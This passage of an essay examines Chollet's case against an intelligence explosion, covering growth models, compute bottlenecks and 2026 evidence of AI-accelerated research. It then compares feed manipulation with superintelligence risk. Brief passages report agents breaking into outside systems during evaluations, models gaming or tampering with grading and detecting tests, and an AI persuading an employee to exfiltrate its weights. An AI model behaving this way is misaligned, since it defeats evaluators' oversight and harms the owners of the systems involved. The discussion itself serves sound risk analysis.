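Here $A$ is ability, which in their paper means the quality of AI algorithms, and $L$ is research labor. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much extra labor helps. If $\lambda=1$, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If $\lambda$ is smaller, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\varphi$ describes how past progress affects further progress. When $\varphi$ is below 1, each 1% improvement takes more labor than the last.

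Suppose AI does all the research. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so $L$ grows in proportion to $A$. In suitable units the equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=A^{\varphi+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=1$, and with ability starting at 1 and at first growing by 1 unit a year, small differences in $\varphi$ have enormous effects:

| $\varphi$ | Type of growth | Ability after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
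|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | linear | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| −0.5 | between linear and exponential | 2.3 | 4 | 9 |
| 0 | exponential | 2.7 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 0.2 | explosion | 3.1 | 12.9 | 3,125 |

With $\varphi=0.2$, the formula gives infinite ability after five years. Nothing real becomes infinite, so Chollet is right that some limit would stop the growth. But a limit prevents the danger only if it comes early enough. Yudkowsky gives the example of a supernova, which isn't infinitely hot but would still kill someone in a fire-resistant suit.

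The table also shows that diminishing returns do not rule out an explosion. With $\varphi=0.2$, each proportional improvement is harder than the one before, but the supply of AI labor grows faster than the difficulty. Good's argument has a gap too. Machines that design better machines need not produce an explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

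The history of science cannot settle which row applies to AI, because scientific discoveries do not directly create more scientists. A discovery in physics may lead to better computers, but the extra physicists came from growing populations and budgets. Whether progress is "linear" also depends on the unit. If an algorithm needs a third as much computing power each year, the count of efficiency triplings grows linearly, but the number of copies a company can run grows exponentially, and the feedback loop depends on the number of copies.

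A more useful measure is how fast algorithms improve relative to how fast research effort grows. Under steady growth this ratio equals $\lambda/(1-\varphi)$, and for $\varphi$ below 1 it exceeds 1 exactly when $\varphi+\lambda$ does. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If $\lambda=1$, those estimates put $\varphi$ between about 0.17 and 0.47, in the explosive range. If the ratio stayed in its estimated range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They stress that the data are limited and the uncertainty is substantial.

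### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this need as one of the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion from better software alone. In Whitfill and Wu's full model, research effort combines labor with computing power, and a number $\sigma$ measures how easily one can replace the other.

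As an invented example, take a lab where the two inputs have equal weight. Labor increases a thousandfold while the number of chips stays fixed:

| $\sigma$ | Research effort rises by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 266 |

When $\sigma$ is below 1, extra labor can't raise effort above a ceiling, which in this example is double its starting level. An explosion then requires $\varphi$ above 1, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. When $\sigma$ is above 1, the earlier condition applies, so an explosion only requires $\varphi+\lambda$ above 1. Yudkowsky guessed in 2017 that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, progress might be only 50 times faster. In this example, that would put $\sigma$ a little above 1.

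Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from the staff numbers, wages and computing costs of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they counted raw computing power, they got 2.58, which would allow an explosion. When they instead counted how many experiments a lab could run at nearly the scale of its largest models, they got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

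The same 27 observations therefore support opposite answers. The second estimate looks especially unreliable, because Whitfill and Wu lacked yearly figures for research computing and assumed it was always a third of training computing. That assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, although this number is what they wanted to study. But the first estimate does not account for the possibility that larger models require larger experiments. A year later, Chan and colleagues still describe the evidence as mixed. Much depends on whether human or AI researchers can use small experiments to predict what will work at large scale.

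Partial automation creates another bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI that improves only one of two processes that training requires. If each process uses half the computing power and the AI eliminates the computing power needed for one, total efficiency only doubles, and progress then stalls until AI can improve the other process. They expect "growth spurts" of this kind, which are close to what Chollet had in mind.

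### The evidence of 2026

Chollet wrote, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, that mathematics was "not advancing significantly faster today than it did in 1920". *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

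Open problems in mathematics are now being solved much faster than in 2017 because AI has added problem-solving ability. That is hard to reconcile with Chollet's view that people are not limited by their brains. However, mathematics is the most favorable case for such a speedup, since a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. Chollet had allowed in 2019 that explosive growth was probably possible "to some extent" within a specific field. Proving theorems faster is also different from improving the AI that proves them.

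The experimental sciences are more likely to fit Chollet's description. Laboratories still have to test the hypotheses AI proposes, and if they can't keep up, testing becomes the bottleneck. Chan and colleagues suggest that progress in fields such as biology may have to depend more on real-world feedback, which is slower, noisier or more expensive than the automatic checks available in mathematics and coding.

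AI research falls somewhere between, because its experiments are expensive but run on computers. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that the feedback loop was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself. They calculated that each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale of AI performance, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual gain since coding agents arrived at about 9%. They call the calculation rough and note that the gain has been increasing.

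In November the evaluation organization METR published an investigation of research at Anthropic. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the investigation, thinks the company has already crossed that threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

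These findings are compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, because a doubled pace could come from a large one-time gain in researchers' productivity, and a loop can speed up progress considerably while being too weak to sustain the acceleration. AI companies also keep adding chips, so they are consuming the exponentially growing resources that Chollet describes. But he expected friction to absorb the gains and keep progress linear, and that has not happened at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project now expect that in 2027 an AI company would probably rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. A bottleneck could still appear before then.

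### What Chollet has revised

Chollet retreated early from the claim that an intelligence explosion is impossible. In 2019 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that his argument was not a mathematical proof and that he only wanted to question a dominant narrative. He has since changed his timeline much more. In the same interview he said that human-level AI was not very close, though he saw no reason why it would never arrive. In March 2026 he forecast AGI around 2030.

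Ndea, the lab Chollet co-founded, aims to build AGI for rapid scientific progress. That aim fits awkwardly with the essay's claim, which Yudkowsky quotes, that "better brains" would affect civilization's self-improvement no more than earlier technologies had. But it is consistent with his argument about bottlenecks, since in 2019 he accepted that people can accelerate any problem-solving process and denied only that the acceleration would typically become an explosion.

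AI scores on Chollet's own tests have also risen quickly. His ARC-AGI series tests whether an AI can work out unfamiliar tasks. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, humans could solve all of its environments, while leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to the company's models and 70.3% on the standard one. The rise makes a forecast of AGI around 2030 look cautious, though neither of Astra's scores measures whether an AI can improve AI. Chollet has said since 2017 that a system's performance depends on its surroundings as well as its "brain", and the gap between the two setups supports this.

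Chollet has not withdrawn his case against an explosion. His site still attributes the idea to "a profound misunderstanding" of intelligence and of self-improving systems, and still lists his 2012 essay "The Singularity Is Not Coming", summarized there as arguing that scientific progress has been linear despite exponential investment. He can consistently expect AGI by 2030 and no explosion afterwards, because when AI matches people is a separate question from how fast it then improves. His answer to the second question requires either that $\varphi+\lambda$ be too low in AI research to produce an explosion, or that computing power be too hard to replace with labor. The estimates so far establish neither.

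## Whether manipulation and superintelligence are rival worries

Chollet's position could mean that manipulation will come sooner than superintelligence, that it will do more harm, or that superintelligence is no real danger. These claims are independent, so someone can expect manipulation to come first and still think superintelligence would do more harm.

### What Chollet has said about the larger danger

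In the 2018 thread, Chollet doesn't commit to any of the three. "You don't need self-aware, superintelligent AI for this to be a dire threat," he wrote, in a passage quoted by VentureBeat. On this view, mass manipulation is a danger whether or not superintelligence arrives, but it remains open whether superintelligence would be a danger too.

A year later, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman asked Chollet about long-term existential threats, and his answer supports the first claim. He said that feeds and biased algorithms already posed "concrete and present dangers", whereas nobody could yet see what the dangers of AI would be in 50 or 100 years. His answer doesn't support the claim that manipulation is worse, since he could hardly rank manipulation above a danger he thought nobody could see.

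He came closest to the third claim in posts he wrote while still at Google, which appear in The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*. He described "AI doomers" and "singularitarians", who expect AI to bring a paradise, as similar cults about the end of the world. Some people had told him they no longer saved for retirement because they expected AI to kill them within 20 years or make everyone rich. The Decoder paraphrases him as saying that a takeover by Skynet, the military AI of the *Terminator* films, was not a worry and that AI at the time still lacked intelligence and generality. According to the episode summary of MLST's podcast interview *Pattern Recognition vs True Intelligence* (2024), he did not share other researchers' apocalyptic concerns and thought that intelligence is only a tool, so what matters is how people use it.

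Both sources predate Chollet's March 2026 forecast that AGI will arrive around 2030. If AI is about to become general, its current lack of generality is no longer much of a reason for calm. He may have other reasons, and these older remarks don't establish what he thinks of extinction risk now.

The 2019 answer also treated the larger danger, superintelligence, as distant, which many researchers no longer do. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". If Christiano is right, the two dangers have similar timescales, and the claim that manipulation comes sooner is no longer a reason to put off dealing with superintelligence.

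### From "no explosion" to "no catastrophe"

Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion concerns how fast AI improves. It doesn't rule out catastrophe, because a slowly improving system can also become dangerous.

Suppose AI now has one unit of ability, is currently gaining one unit a year, and becomes dangerous at ten units. Under the explosive growth in the previous section's table ($\varphi=0.2$), it reaches the dangerous level in about 1.8 years. Exponential growth takes 2.3 years and linear growth takes 9. If Chollet is right that progress stays linear, people gain about seven valuable years to notice and fix problems, but AI still reaches the dangerous level.

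An OpenAI researcher tests a similar inference in *Personal Statement on AI Risk*. The researcher accepts much of what critics say about language models, including that they need an extraordinary amount of data and learn only superficially once in use. The researcher writes that one could even define intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into competence, and that by this definition the models lag far behind people. This definition is close to Chollet's own standard, the ability to handle new situations. But the researcher denies that such inefficiency keeps models from becoming better at steering the world.

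The statement's main worry doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion either. Models are getting better at detecting tests, so good behavior in a test is becoming weaker evidence of how they would behave unobserved. Slower progress would give researchers more time to solve this problem, but running more of the same tests would not help much.

The idea that intelligence is only a tool has a different weakness. Chollet himself told Fridman that feeds showed "very dangerous dynamics" even without any intent to manipulate. If so, asking how people choose to use a tool misses part of the danger, because a system can do harm by pursuing a badly chosen objective function that its owners thought was harmless.

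### Feeds as a small case of a larger problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used social media feeds as an example in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about the risk of losing control of advanced AI. He argued that a feed that maximizes clicks may push users toward extreme political views, because this makes their clicks easier to predict. He worried that a far more capable system with an objective chosen just as carelessly would do far more damage.

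Chollet and Russell described nearly the same mechanism within a year or so of each other. Both took it as a reason to worry about feeds, but Russell also took it as a reason to worry about what comes after them. His claim that real feeds had radicalized people went beyond the evidence of 2019, and later simulations by Kasirzadeh and Evans and by Carroll and colleagues showed only that such a strategy can emerge if users are easy enough to change. But Russell's larger argument depends more on that possibility than on the number of people radicalized.

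Christiano makes a related argument about today's models. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as Forbes Australia reported that month in *'Sock puppets'*. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. A score stands in for help much as a click stands in for a video's value to the viewer. The main difference is that a feed can only choose and order posts, whereas an agent with access to computers may be able to tamper with the grading itself.

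METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored. Anthropic reported in September that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests. These incidents fit neither of Chollet's categories, because the agents were not manipulating the public and were not superintelligent.

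Other writers on AI risk treat persuasion as a possible route to catastrophe. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) raises the possibility of an "AI takeover without AGI or agency" in its subtitle. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, was less alarmed than Chollet. He expected the tools to improve slowly and defenses to improve alongside them, so that society's ability to reason together would get worse, though not massively. AI has since become more persuasive than expert debaters, so his expectation of slow improvement looks doubtful. The tiny effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion fits his forecast better.

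In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, was unsure whether powerful persuasion was a threat of its own, an example of how hard it is to make AI do what people intend (alignment), or just one of the ways the world would change. She came to think that the bigger risk might arise after people had solved alignment in the narrow sense that each AI does what its user asks, because users would ask for persuasion. This is close to Chollet's fear of a government or company using a working system to control opinion, which better alignment in the narrow sense would not prevent.

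Persuasion also matters to a misaligned AI that needs human help. A talk published by FAR.AI, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, calls influence over people "foundational" to other threats. An AI might need to talk an employee into copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a computer outside the company. It would have to persuade only one person with the right password, not control a population, so the modest average effects in the persuasion experiments are not very reassuring here.

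Some people in the AI safety community think it neglects automated manipulation. In *AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks* (2023), a LessWrong forum writer called "trevor" argued that the community underestimates this threat and is itself an attractive target. A "clown attack" discredits an idea by ensuring that people first hear it from someone they look down on. A feed is well suited to this because it can select the messenger without having to write anything. This resembles Chollet's example of a platform that selects who sees a user's post, and both remain largely untested.

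### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

The two worries could still compete for attention. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere, told the Financial Times in 2023 that debating extinction at length was "an absurd use of our time and the public's mind space". He wanted people to discuss a risk close to Chollet's instead, that AI could now flood social media with accounts nobody could tell from humans (Fortune, 2023). *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argued from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control it.

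The dispute returned in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centers and AI weapons while executives grow rich. The machine learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is a science-fiction term. He did not mind people discussing it as science fiction, but thought it "very, very harmful" as the dominant way of talking about AI, partly because of its effect on young people. Chollet made a similar complaint about people who had stopped saving for retirement.

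Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, they showed participants news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were already more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

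This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two dangers, but weaker evidence about institutions. A person can worry about both without worrying less about either, while legislatures have limited time in session and newspapers have limited staff. Reading a few headlines also differs from living through months of coverage. To show that extinction warnings crowd out the regulation of feeds, someone would need to find bills, budgets or investigations that the warnings displaced.

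Several critics also attribute the warnings to the motives or psychology of the people who give them. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, calls them science fiction and part of a PR wave meant to shape regulation, according to Constantin's *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (2026). Chollet said in 2019 that the singularity resembles religious stories of an apocalypse followed by paradise, and that people defend it because it has become part of their identity. Such explanations may be true of many people, but they don't help determine whether the warnings are correct. Facebook's critics also had motives in 2018, such as hurting a rival or selling newspapers, and Chollet himself worked for a competitor.

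A person can dismiss the prospect of superintelligence and still worry about the companies that pursue it. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Newport (2026) argues that Anthropic and OpenAI are many technical innovations away from superintelligence and that talk of self-improving AI is a "rhetorical crutch". But as the title indicates, he still thinks pursuing superintelligence can cause harm.

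### Letting users set the goal

Chollet proposed letting users define the objective function that their feeds optimize. He considered it totalitarian for companies to nudge people toward better opinions, even with good intentions. A YouTube user might ask the feed to maximize how fast they learn about a subject, taking accuracy into account. Anyone who felt manipulated could switch to another algorithm. In 2019 he thought users would probably never get this control.

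EU law has since required a small part of it. The Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, requires platforms to explain the main criteria they use to recommend content. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each feed that does not rely on profiling. After the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, an Amsterdam court ordered the company in October 2025 to stop discarding Dutch users' choice of such a feed when they closed the app or moved to another part of it.

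The EU option lets users opt out of profiling, whereas Chollet wanted feeds to consider "the goals and the profiles of each user". Without data about a user, a feed can't select what would teach them fastest. Bluesky, a smaller social network, comes closer to what he wanted. Since 2023 it has let outside developers build feeds that users can choose from. In December 2025, Instagram began showing people an editable list of the topics it infers they like in its short videos. But choosing topics doesn't change the objective function, so a user who asks for more astronomy may still get whichever astronomy videos people watch longest.

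Some people use the simplest alternative, a chronological feed. A quarter of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X already did, though paid volunteers may not be typical. Platforms have little reason to promote chronological feeds if people who use them spend less time on the platform. Switching may also leave some of the algorithm's effects in place, since users still follow the accounts it led them to.

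Chollet doubted that feedback buttons, such as a thumbs-up on Spotify, were enough. He said they work tolerably for people with average tastes but give no control over the algorithm's objective. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) supports his doubts. Using data from more than 20,000 YouTube users, Mozilla found that "Don't recommend channel", the most effective button, prevented only 43% of unwanted recommendations, while the dislike button prevented 12%.

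In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with one based on which posts users said they wanted. The second contained less anger and less hostility toward the other side, but it may also have strengthened echo chambers, because users were less keen on posts from political opponents. Chollet wanted feeds both to give people what they ask for and to improve public debate, and stronger echo chambers would be a failure only by the second aim.

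### When people cannot state their goals

Fridman pointed out that even with a checkbox for "learning", somebody has to decide what counts as learning. He said he had learned a lot from a documentary about people who believe the Earth is flat, which might teach another viewer nothing or put them off. Chollet answered that this was mostly a matter of interface design. He thought it unrealistic to give users a set of knobs, so they should say what they want to achieve.

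The knobs are hard to avoid, though. Suppose a feed measures learning by asking users whether they learned something. In an invented example, 70% say yes to a surprising but mostly false video that scores 0.2 for accuracy, and 50% say yes to a sound one that scores 0.9. If the feed gives accuracy a weight of $w$, it prefers the sound video only when

$$0.5+0.9w>0.7+0.2w,$$

that is, when $w$ is above about 0.29. Somebody has to choose $w$, and few users would know how. Somebody also has to score the videos for accuracy. If the platform does both, much of the control that Chollet wanted to hand to users goes back to the company.

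Language models make this easier than it was in 2019. People can now describe what they want in ordinary sentences, and Piccardi and colleagues have built a browser extension that reorders a feed without the platform's help. A user could run similar software for their own purposes. It would still have to interpret vague requests, but the user could correct its mistakes.

A further difficulty is that the feed may change the person who gives it instructions. In Carroll and colleagues' simulations, a penalty for shifting users' preferences reduced this problem. But someone who asks to learn wants to change, and may end up with interests they could not have named at the start. A penalty on all change would discourage the learning they asked for, so the system has to tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones. The changed user's approval isn't enough to show that a change was welcome, since a successful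 manipulator would get that approval too.

Letting users choose an algorithm's goals would also do little against the deliberate control that Chollet feared from governments. A government that took over a platform to control opinion would have no reason to offer users that choice, and could ignore what they chose if it did. User control is better suited to the unintended harms of optimizing for engagement.

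In the same interview, Fridman asked how hard it would be to build human values into algorithms. Chollet replied that this was "really all about objective function engineering". He expected it to become a job title, because people would increasingly concentrate on what drives a system as they automated everything else. Under his remedy, ordinary users would define the objectives for their own feeds, but they will need a great deal of help if doing this well takes specialist engineers.

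Russell agrees that the objective is what matters but doubts that even specialists can write a complete one. He proposes that a machine should stay uncertain about what people want and treat their instructions and behavior as evidence. A feed built this way would treat a request to learn astronomy as a first clue, check whether the results were what the user had in mind, and let the user overrule it. This is better than a fixed objective for people who cannot state their goals precisely, but the feed would still be learning those goals from someone it had influenced.
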